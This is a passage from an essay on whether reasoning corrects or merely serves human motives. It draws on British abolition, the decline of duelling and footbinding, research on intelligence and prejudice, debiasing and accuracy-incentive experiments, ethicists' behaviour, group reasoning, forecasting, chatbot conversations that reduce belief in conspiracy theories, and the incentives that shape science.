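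The American historian Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that there had been no decline before 1807. The West Indies' share of British overseas trade peaked at about a fifth in the years just before abolition. British ships were carrying 52% of the slaves taken across the Atlantic, and that share was rising. Drescher chose a title that compares abolition to economic suicide.

Kaufmann and Pape regard the theory of decline as discredited, though some historians still defend parts of it. David Ryden argues that a glut of sugar had left the planters in serious trouble by 1807, which would have made them easier to defeat. Enslaved people also made slavery more expensive to maintain, above all through the Haitian Revolution and the Jamaican revolt of 1831. But a temporary glut doesn't explain why Britain spent the next sixty years trying to stop a slave trade that other countries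 still found profitable.

If Drescher is right, abolition did not serve Britain's economic interests, but it could still have served other motives. Kaufmann and Pape find that the campaign's strongest supporters were Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England. The law barred Dissenters from the universities and many public offices, and West Indian planters harassed and sometimes killed Dissenting missionaries. Dissenters saw the planters, the aristocracy and the established Church as parts of one corrupt system, so attacking slavery was also a way of attacking people who oppressed them at home. Many also believed that God would punish England for slavery. Quakers asked in a 1783 pamphlet, "can it be expected that this great iniquity will go unpunished?"

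Politicians had simpler reasons for supporting abolition. Dissenters made up about a fifth of the electorate after 1832, a larger share than the margin between the main parties, and few governments wanted to offend them. In 1807, conservative members of Parliament had found it easier to give up the slave trade than to let more people vote.

Historian Christopher Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006) adds another motive. Many British people had thought slavery was wrong for decades without doing anything about it. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown describes how people who read about the slave trade were shocked and then carried on as before. He says a main theme of his book is this gap between holding a value and feeling compelled to act on it. John Newton, who wrote "Amazing Grace", captained slave ships for several years after his religious conversion. He didn't publicly attack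 the trade until 1788, more than thirty years after leaving it.

Brown thinks the American Revolution helped to close the gap between disapproving of slavery and acting against it. The rebels accused Britain of forcing slaves on them, and their British critics asked why slave owners were demanding liberty so loudly. Because each side used slavery to discredit the other, opposing it became a way to prove one's virtue. After losing the war, Britain could recover some of its moral standing by acting against the slave trade, and religious reformers could gain respect for their other causes by leading the way. This desire for standing helps explain why people who had been horrified for years finally acted, though it doesn't make their horror insincere.

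### Duels, bound feet and honour

In *The Honor Code* (2010), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah found the same pattern in three other reforms: the end of duelling in Britain, of footbinding in China and of slavery in the British Empire. The arguments against each practice had long been familiar, and the practice ended when people came to think it dishonourable.

British gentlemen knew that killing a man in a duel was legally murder and that the Church considered it a sin. They fought because a man who refused a challenge lost his standing as a gentleman. The Duke of Wellington fought a duel in 1829 while he was prime minister. Within about thirty years, duelling had practically disappeared from Britain. Appiah thinks this was partly because newspapers made fun of duellists and partly because shopkeepers had started to fight duels too, so duelling no longer showed that a man was a gentleman.

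China's rulers tried to ban footbinding in the seventeenth century and failed. In 1898 the reformer Kang Youwei told the emperor that the custom made foreigners laugh at China. In one rural district south of Beijing, nearly all women born before 1890 had bound feet, and no women born after 1919 did.

Honour may not be the only reason foot-binding ended. Reformers also founded societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The political scientist Gerry Mackie thinks these promises mattered most, because they meant that a girl with natural feet could still find a husband. The anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates argue that mothers bound girls' feet to keep them sitting at spinning and other handwork, and stopped when factory cloth made that work worthless. If they are right, the custom ended partly because families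 no longer gained financially from it.

The arguments against slavery were also old. Gregory of Nyssa, a bishop in what is now Turkey, preached against owning people in the fourth century, and Quakers in Pennsylvania wrote a protest against it in 1688, though Pinker, in *Enlightenment Wars*, says that people singled out slavery as a moral blight only during the Enlightenment. Appiah thinks what changed was that British people came to see slavery as a stain on their country's honour. Working people also resented it because it implied that manual labour, which they did themselves, was fit only for slaves.

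Appiah's theory is better at explaining when a practice ends than why people turn against it. Honour can favour either side. Southern slaveholders also cared intensely about theirs, and it made them less willing to give way to abolitionists. A country can be ashamed of slavery only if enough people already believe slavery is shameful, and somebody has to persuade them. The old arguments were therefore probably necessary, though not enough.

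### Transcended or redirected?

If abolitionists had overcome the desire for status rather than redirected it, they should have kept going when their cause brought them no credit. The 1790s come close to testing this. War with revolutionary France made reformers look disloyal, and the French abolition of slavery made abolitionism look French. The popular campaign collapsed, but William Wilberforce, the movement's leader in Parliament, kept introducing bills that failed. Support revived after Napoleon restored slavery in 1802, when opposing slavery became a way to show that Britain was better than France.

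So a small group kept working for abolition while it was unpopular, and many more people joined once it became respectable. Their support had limits. In 1846 Parliament stopped protecting sugar grown by free workers, which made sugar cheaper in Britain and increased the demand for slaves in Cuba and Brazil.

American Quakers who owned slaves faced a harder choice than the British petitioners, most of whom owned none. From the 1750s John Woolman, a tailor from New Jersey, visited Quaker slaveholders at home and tried to persuade them to free the people they owned, and some did. In 1776 the Quakers' Philadelphia meeting decided to expel members who refused, and most of the remaining owners then complied. Woolman's arguments had persuaded the community, but many owners freed their slaves only when they risked losing their place in it. They wanted to belong as much as before, but now that led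 them to act against their financial interests.

A few people did more than their neighbours would have asked. In 1791 Robert Carter, one of the richest planters in Virginia, began to free about 500 people because he had become convinced that slavery was contrary to religion and justice. Thomas Jefferson, who had a far more powerful mind and wrote eloquently about the evil of slavery, owned more than 600 people over his lifetime and freed only a handful. Two examples prove little, but they show that seeing the force of an argument and acting on it are different abilities.

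### Ability, tolerance and dislike

If reasoning makes people more impartial, more intelligent people should be more tolerant. In *Bright Children Become Enlightened Adults*, Deary, Batty and Gale (2008) followed 7,070 people born in Britain in 1970. Those who scored higher on intelligence tests at ten were more likely at thirty to oppose racism, support working mothers, hold liberal social views and trust democracy. Education explained part of the link, but social class explained none. *Bright Minds and Dark Attitudes* (Hodson and Busseri, 2012) found that lower ability in childhood predicted more racism in adulthood in two British samples with 15,874 people in total, largely because lower ability predicted more conservative views.

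These studies measured ability about twenty years before they measured attitudes, so the attitudes can't have caused the scores. But able people may have reasoned their way to tolerance, or just learned more quickly which opinions educated people respect. Geoffrey Wodtke's research on white Americans, summarised by The Journalist's Resource, suggests that learning matters. Those with high verbal ability generally rejected prejudice and supported racial equality in principle, but they didn't necessarily support policies meant to bring it about. High scorers born early in the twentieth century also expressed some of the old-fashioned racism of their time, which we wouldn't expect if ability by itself led people to tolerance.

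Intelligent people's views on money look less selfless. In *Higher levels of childhood intelligence predict increased support for economic conservatism*, Lewis and Bates found that more intelligent children in two British samples of more than 7,100 people each grew up to be more conservative about economic policy. In *Does intelligence predict increased support for economic conservatism?*, they suggest that more intelligent people expected to earn more and so had more to lose from redistribution. Education and social class explained only part of the link, so self-interest may not be the only reason.

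In *Answering unresolved questions about the relationship between cognitive ability and prejudice*, Brandt and Crawford (2016) found that people of higher and lower cognitive ability were about equally biased overall, but against different groups. In their sample of 5,914 Americans, people of lower ability were colder towards groups they saw as liberal or unconventional, and towards groups that people don't choose to belong to, such as ethnic minorities. People of higher ability were colder towards groups seen as conservative and conventional. PsyPost gives Christians, the military and big business as examples.

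Equally strong biases aren't necessarily equally bad, since disliking big business for what it does is different from disliking people for their race. Some of the dislikes held by people of higher ability may have been reasonable. The ability test also measured only vocabulary, as Brandt acknowledged to Medical Xpress.

*Cognitive Ability, But Not Cognitive Reflection Predicts Expressing Greater Political Animosity* (Cassario, Vallabha and colleagues, 2024) then took people's own politics into account, using American election surveys from 2012 and 2016 in which people rated more than twenty groups from cold to warm. The table shows, in points out of 100, how much colder people felt towards a group at the far end of the other political side than towards one at the far end of their own. "Lower" and "higher" mean one standard deviation below and above average on the vocabulary test.

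| | Lower ability | Higher ability |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals, 2012 | 12 | 38 |
| Liberals, 2016 | 30 | 51 |
| Conservatives, 2012 | 34 | 44 |
| Conservatives, 2016 | 34 | 33 |

Able liberals took sides much more strongly than other liberals, as the amplification claim predicts. Among conservatives, the difference was smaller in 2012 and absent in 2016. Cassario and colleagues suggest that able people know better which groups are on which side. A liberal who doesn't realise that a group opposes her views has no political reason to dislike it. If that is the explanation, ability helped people apply their loyalties but didn't make those loyalties stronger. In a separate sample of 3,498 people, cognitive reflection made no difference to how strongly they took sides.

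More able people may still treat the groups they dislike more fairly than less able people do. In *Disliked but free to speak*, De keersmaecker, Bostyn and colleagues also found that more able people felt colder towards conservative groups and warmer towards liberal ones, but were more willing to let groups on both sides speak freely. Heterodox Academy reports that this pattern held for every group in American surveys from 1974 to 2018. The pattern is consistent with reasoning correcting how people act on their dislikes without changing the dislikes themselves. But supporting free speech in a survey requires no sacrifice, and Wodtke's able respondents were also more generous about principles than about policies.

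## What helps people correct their own motives?

The simplest remedy for bias is to ask people to be fair. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested this remedy on people with strong views about the death penalty, who read evidence for and against the claim that executions deter murder. According to *How to overcome bias* (Stafford, 2017), some participants were told to weigh the evidence as impartially as a judge or juror. Others were told to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

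Asking people to be fair made no difference, and both sides still thought the evidence favoured them. But participants who imagined the opposite result rated welcome and unwelcome studies about equally, and their opinions didn't become more extreme. In a second experiment, about testing first impressions of someone's personality, considering the opposite again worked better than trying to be fair. People who believe they are already fair can't do much with a request for fairness, but they can answer a specific question, as Perkins's students did.

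*How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* (2024) lists two less favorable explanations. People may move to a position midway between their opinion and its opposite, or they may just become less sure. Either would make opinions more moderate, but that brings people closer to the truth only if their opinions were too extreme before.

The effect has also been hard to repeat. In a preregistered 2023 study, neither considering the opposite nor learning about bias significantly reduced unfair judgements of evidence. An appeal to social norms made people more willing to read the other side, perhaps because they wanted to fit in, but it didn't make them judge what they read more fairly. In *What happened and what proves you wrong?* (2026), 293 people judged whether an innocent suspect was guilty, and those told to look for evidence against their own view were no more accurate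 than the rest.

Training may do more than a single instruction. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) gave 40 minutes of training to 71 analysts who assess dangers such as floods and terrorism, and to 118 master's students. The training included an exercise based on NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Afterwards both groups were less inclined to look only for evidence that would confirm a hypothesis. But the study had no untrained comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking the test twice. The test also measured how people check a hypothesis, which may differ from how they treat a conclusion they badly want.

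A warning about party loyalty had mixed results in Ferrari (2026), *Does Informing Partisans About Partisan Bias Reduce Partisan Bias?* Some participants read that people often back a policy because their party does, and may end up supporting policies they would otherwise reject. When participants heard that Republicans in Congress supported a policy, the warning reduced the influence of this news by 13.8 percentage points among Republicans and about 6 among Democrats, though the effect among Democrats was only marginally significant. When the parties' positions were reversed, the warning had no detectable effect.

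### Easier sums and payment for accuracy

People are less able to reach the answer they want when the right one is obvious. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, gave British participants a version of Kahan's table about whether allowing more Muslim prayer rooms in German towns increased support for extremism. Everyone then saw the table again with some help, which in the first experiment, with 974 people, was a paragraph that worked through the calculation. This reduced the bias only slightly, probably because many people didn't read the paragraph carefully.

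In the second experiment, with 1,004 people, the researchers put the percentages in the table itself. These are the shares of correct answers among people who scored high or low on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, which measures support for obedience and tradition:

| | Answer suited their politics | Answer did not | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| High scorers, numbers only | 64% | 31% | 33 |
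| High scorers, with percentages | 64% | 62% | 2 |
| Low scorers, numbers only | 66% | 47% | 19 |
| Low scorers, with percentages | 87% | 74% | 13 |

High scorers did twice as well as before when the answer was unwelcome, but no better when it was welcome. No group saw the plain table twice, so practice may explain part of the improvement, but it would hardly explain why high scorers improved on only one kind of answer.

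Making figures easier to read doesn't always reduce bias. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, gave 1,000 Americans Kahan's problems either as tables or as shaded lines of equal length. People got 56% right with the lines and 43% with the tables. But the lines helped just as much on problems about skin cream as on problems about gun control, so they made people more accurate without making them noticeably less partisan. Percentages may have worked better because people had only two numbers to compare.

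Payment can also make people more careful. In 2015 John Bullock and colleagues reported that small payments for correct answers cut the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions by more than half. When they also paid a little for "don't know", the gap shrank by about 80%. Many people had evidently been giving their party's answer without being sure of it, and in those cases payment changed what they said more than what they believed.

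Steve Rathje and colleagues (2023) paid Americans to judge correctly whether news headlines were true, which reduced partisan bias by about 30%. People mainly became more willing to accept true news that suited the other party. When the researchers instead paid people to pick out headlines that their political allies would like, accuracy fell. A dollar or so was enough to improve or worsen people's judgement, but few people get paid for being right about politics.

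### Open-mindedness and curiosity

It would be more useful if people looked for opposing evidence without being prompted or paid, as actively open-minded people are supposed to. If high scorers on tests of open-mindedness are no less biased towards their own side than low scorers, that may be partly because the tests measure agreement with maxims about evidence, which people can agree with but not follow.

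Stanovich and Toplak also found a flaw in their own questionnaire. Several items said that people should revise their beliefs when they meet new evidence. Religious participants seem to have taken "beliefs" to mean their faith, so they scored as closed-minded even if they were willing to change their minds about taxes or diets. When the researchers reworded the items, the link between religion and low scores became much weaker. Some earlier findings attributed to open-mindedness may therefore have reflected secularity instead.

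Curiosity may be more promising. In 2017 Dan Kahan and colleagues measured how interested Americans were in science, partly by offering them a choice of things to read. Partisans who know more science disagree more about climate change, but those who were more curious about science did not. The more curious people on both sides were more worried about it. Kahan's group then let people choose between an article that supported their view of climate change and one that went against it. Less curious people preferred the article that agreed with them, while more curious people tended to choose whichever headline promised a surprise, even if it went against their side.

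Curiosity differs from the other remedies because it is itself a motive. Someone who enjoys surprises has a reason to read evidence that party loyalty would otherwise lead her to avoid. But Kahan's group measured people's curiosity rather than changing it, so some other difference between more and less curious people may explain the results. Choosing an article to read, as the participants did, is also easier than giving up an opinion.

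### Ethics professors and ethics students

If reflecting on right and wrong improves conduct, people who do it for a living should behave better than others. To test this, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed nearly 600 American professors, among other studies. Ethicists held stricter opinions than other professors on some subjects, but they did not vote more often, and they were about as likely to answer emails that appeared to come from students. Separately, Schwitzgebel found that specialised ethics books were more likely to be missing from university libraries than comparable books in other areas of philosophy.

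The clearest gap between opinion and conduct concerned meat:

| | Thought regularly eating mammals was wrong | Had eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal |
|---|---|---|
| Ethicists | 60% | 37% |
| Other philosophers | 45% | 33% |
| Professors in other subjects | 19% | 45% |

Yet an ethics class changed what students ate. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) ran an experiment with 1,143 students in four large philosophy courses. Some discussion groups read an article against eating factory-farmed meat, talked about it and could watch a short film. The others studied charitable giving. Afterwards, 43% of the first group and 29% of the second agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was wrong. In receipts from the campus cafés, the share of purchases that included meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who had discussed meat and stayed at 52% among the others.

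These results conflict less than they seem. The class reduced meat purchases by seven percentage points, and ethicists reported eating mammal meat eight points less often than professors in other subjects. The margin of error for that difference is about ten points in a survey of that size, so Schwitzgebel and Rust could easily have missed an effect as large as the class's. When Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner surveyed 417 professors in German-speaking countries, ethicists again behaved much like their colleagues, except that they reported eating less meat.

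The studies also compare different things. The students heard an argument that was new to many of them, about a choice they would face again at lunch. The professors had known such arguments for years, and those whose habits the arguments could change had probably changed them already. Most of what ethicists study, such as the nature of obligation, also has no such direct application to everyday conduct like answering email.

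Another reason, Schwitzgebel suggests, is that people mostly aim to be about as good as those around them, so an ethicist who decides that a common practice is wrong may conclude that everyone, including himself, is a little worse than he thought, and carry on. The wish to be accepted doesn't push him to improve if his colleagues eat meat too. Students in the class discussed the question with each other, and some may have eaten less meat because their classmates seemed to disapprove of it. The film may also have moved them more than the argument did.

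We know little about how long such changes last. Andrew Jalil and colleagues followed American students for three years after a 50-minute talk about meat, the climate and health. The students continued to buy meat about 9% less often than students who had heard a different talk. The talk about meat appealed to the students' concern for their own health as well as to their conscience.

### Reasoning with other people

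Groups can solve problems that most of their members can't solve alone. In the standard version of the Wason selection task, which Dawson and colleagues adapted, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and people choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The correct choice is E and 7, but most people choose only E, or E and 4.

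David Moshman and Molly Geil gave this task to students in 1998. Only 9% of those who worked alone got it right, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. If 9% of students can solve it alone, the chance that a group of *n* includes at least one who can is

1 − (1 − 0.09)ⁿ

which is 38% for five people and 43% for six. So the groups didn't succeed just by including someone who already knew the answer. In some of them, discussion must have produced an answer that no member would have found alone.

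Mercier reports that when one member of a group has the right answer to a logic puzzle such as the Wason selection task, that person nearly always convinces the rest, as his and Sperber's theory predicts. Discussion also helps children as young as five, and it improves medical diagnoses and economic forecasts. But people have no stake in which answer to a logic puzzle is right. Mercier adds that discussion helps only when people disagree and share some interest in getting the answer right.

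Political discussion often lacks one or both. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie gathered small groups in two Colorado cities, one liberal and one conservative, to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex unions. After talking to people who mostly agreed with them, liberals became more liberal and conservatives more conservative. In 2019 organisers brought together 523 American voters of all opinions for a long weekend, with moderators and balanced reading material. Democrats and Republicans ended up closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them most, but few people are willing to give up a weekend for this kind of discussion.

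Expecting to explain oneself can have some of the same benefits. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999 and found that the effect depends on the audience and the timing. If people know what the audience thinks, they tend to say the same. If they have already committed themselves, they look for ways to defend what they did. They think more self-critically when they learn, before deciding, that they will have to justify themselves to a well-informed audience that cares how they reached their decision and whose views they don't know.

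Suppose the official with the tram line had known from the start that he would have to explain his estimates to auditors, and had no idea whether they liked trams. He would have wanted to impress them as much as he wanted his name in the newspaper, but he could only have done that by finding the mistakes in his estimates before they did. The method has limits. Taber and Lodge's students also expected to explain the issue to people whose opinions they didn't know, and they still chose to read mostly their own side's arguments.

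Researchers who disagree can try adversarial collaboration, in which they design a study together and agree beforehand on what each side predicts. The team that tested the Cognitive Reflection Test against ordinary mathematics problems worked this way. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who did the most to promote the idea, reported with Angus Deaton in 2010 that happiness stops rising once income reaches about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth later found that it keeps rising. In 2023, Kahneman and Killingsworth published a joint analysis with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. They found that happiness levels off only among the unhappiest fifth of people, at about $100,000, and keeps rising among the rest.

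Such agreement is unusual. Kahneman recalled that when a result went against researchers, they seemed to gain about 15 IQ points, which they used to explain it away. In 2025 a large collaboration published a test of two theories of consciousness. Some of each theory's predictions failed, but neither side gave up its theory. Readers, who had less pride at stake, could still see which predictions had failed. Molnar (2024) argues in *The Epistemic Potential of Adversarial Cooperation* that a group reasons best when its members have opposing biases, rather than when each is neutral, because one person then builds up an idea while another tries to knock it down.

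### Forecasting for a score

Tetlock also studied experts whose predictions would be checked. In his 2005 study, 284 experts made thousands of forecasts about politics and economics. Those who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many, especially in long-range forecasts about their own speciality. They seem to have used their knowledge to defend the big idea.

From 2011 to 2015 Tetlock and Mellers led a team in a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence agency. Thousands of volunteers estimated the chances of events such as a change of government or a border clash. A simple version of the scoring rule, known as the Brier score, is

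(*f* − *o*)²

where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster privately thinks that an event has a 70% chance of happening. If she says 70%, she can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she says 100%, to sound confident or to please her friends, she can expect 0.3 × 1² = 0.30. She does best by saying exactly what she believes.

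Mellers and colleagues found that, among 743 forecasters, the more accurate ones scored higher on pattern puzzles (a correlation of about 0.23) and on actively open-minded thinking (about 0.10). How often people updated their forecasts predicted accuracy better than either score (about 0.49), though people who update often may just be working harder. The researchers had also randomly assigned some volunteers to less than an hour of training, which improved their forecasting scores by 6% to 11% in each of the four years.

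The forecasting tournament can't show whether ability and open-mindedness helped by correcting people's motives. The best forecasters won a place on elite teams and the title of "superforecaster". Only accurate forecasts earned this status, so ambition and respect for evidence both led clever people to aim for accuracy.

### Conspiracy theories and chatbots

People who believe in conspiracy theories seldom meet anyone with the patience and knowledge to answer their particular arguments. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had a chatbot do it. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it in three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was no higher two months later. It hardly changed among people who had chatted about something else.

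This suggests that many of these people believed the theory partly because they had never heard a good answer to it. If they had believed only because they wanted to, facts should have had little effect. But most of them still believed the theory to some degree, and motives may explain the belief that remained.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, then tested whether people had changed their minds because they were talking to a machine, which has no party and can't look down on them. They told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that it was an expert. Confidence in a conspiracy theory fell by 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and confidence in other poorly supported beliefs, such as pseudoscience, fell by 5. The label made no difference to either result.

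Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, studied conspiracy theories about COVID-19, a topic that matters more to people's own lives than the assassination of John F. Kennedy, the most common topic in the original trial. Confidence in the theories fell by about 7 points among people who knew they were talking to a chatbot and by nearly twice as much among those who thought they were talking to a person. It rose slightly in a comparison group. The researchers had expected a larger drop among people who knew they were talking to a chatbot, because they thought people would mind losing face less in front of a computer. But participants found the chatbot less neutral than the supposed human and more of a threat to their self-respect.

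Trust in the source matters as well as facts. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT was less able to talk people out of mistaken beliefs about economics when they had reason to think it was politically biased. A chatbot can argue for a false claim as fluently as for a true one, so whether these conversations correct people depends on who writes its instructions.

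### How science uses the wish for credit

Scientists want recognition as much as anyone. The American sociologist Robert Merton wrote in 1942 that there was no good evidence that they are more honest than other people. He thought fraud was rare in science because rivals check one another's work. In a later paper he described the long history of quarrels over who discovered something first. Credit goes to whoever publishes first, so scientists can get it only by sharing their discovery in enough detail for others to challenge it.

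The philosopher Philip Kitcher showed in 1990 that wanting credit can help scientists divide up their work. Suppose ten researchers can work on either of two theories. Theory A has a 60% chance of being right and theory B has a 30% chance. One researcher is enough to find out whether a theory is right, and everyone who worked on the right one shares the credit equally. If each researcher chooses the theory more likely to be right, all ten will work on A, and nobody will find the answer if it is B.

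Now suppose they want credit. With ten people working on A, each can expect 0.6 ÷ 10 = 0.06 of the prize, while someone who moved to B would expect 0.30. People will therefore move until seven are working on A and three on B, when nobody can gain by switching. The chance that someone finds the right theory rises from 60% to 90%. Researchers who cared only about the truth could divide themselves the same way, but they would have to coordinate, and some would have to spend their careers on a theory they thought was probably wrong.

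Michael Strevens, another philosopher of science, added in *The Knowledge Machine* (2020) that scientists may hold a belief for any reason, as long as they argue in print only from observations and experiments. The astronomer Arthur Eddington wanted Einstein's theory of gravity to be true, and in 1919 he gave little weight to eclipse photographs that seemed to contradict it. His rivals could answer him only with better measurements. Over time those measurements supported Einstein, but they would have exposed Eddington's mistake if he had been wrong.

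Scientists can build a reputation by finding other people's mistakes. In 2013 Thomas Herndon, a graduate student in Massachusetts, tried to reproduce a famous result for a class. The Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff had reported that growth collapses in countries whose public debt exceeds 90% of national income. Herndon obtained their spreadsheet and found that a formula had left out five countries. Correcting this and other problems raised average growth in the high-debt group from −0.1% to 2.2%. The discovery made Herndon briefly famous.

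Researchers usually get much less credit for checking results than for finding new ones. Journals prefer new and positive findings, so a researcher who repeats someone else's experiment risks spending a year on something nobody will publish. The wish for credit has also helped errors get into journals. When a large team repeated 100 psychology experiments in 2015, 97% of the originals had reported a significant result, but only 36% of the repeats found one. Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy found in 2021 that studies that failed to replicate had been cited more often than those that succeeded, perhaps because surprising results attract attention.

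It also fails when everyone in a field wants the same answer, since nobody gains by attacking that answer. Accusing a powerful person can also be dangerous. In 2011, young researchers exposed the Dutch psychologist Diederik Stapel, who had been inventing data for years. They first had to gather evidence in secret because he was their dean.

Changing the rules can help. Some journals now decide whether to publish a study before anyone knows its results. In 2021, Anne Scheel and colleagues compared such studies in psychology with ordinary ones. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary studies but only 44% of those accepted in advance. Part of the gap may arise because researchers who choose this route test riskier ideas, but psychologists' guesses are unlikely to be right 96% of the time.

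### Does the motive change?

Most of these arrangements leave people's motives alone. A psychologist who submits her plan in advance may want to be famous as much as she did before, but she no longer gains by hiding a failed prediction. People paid for accuracy pursue it for money, and forecasters and scientists can pursue it for status. In each case people still use their intelligence to serve the motive, in line with the service claim, but the motive does less harm to what they believe or report. Because the motives remain, the old behaviour may well return if the payment stops or the rules change.

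One way to look for a deeper change is to see what people do when the arrangement is gone. Mercier cites long school programmes in which children regularly argued with one another. They later wrote more balanced essays on their own and mentioned more objections to their own views, so they kept a habit learned from opponents even when no opponent was there. The students who heard the talk about meat had nothing to gain from the researchers three years later. Some of them may have come to care about something new, or may have found a way to act on a concern they already had. As with Hume and Nagel, we can't tell which from their purchases.

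People can also redirect an old motive, such as concern for their reputation, toward something new. Kahneman said he enjoyed finding out he had been wrong, because it meant he had learned something. In 2017 he publicly admitted that he had relied on weak studies in his best-selling book. He may have cared about his reputation as much as any of his colleagues did, but he had become able to take pride in correcting himself.
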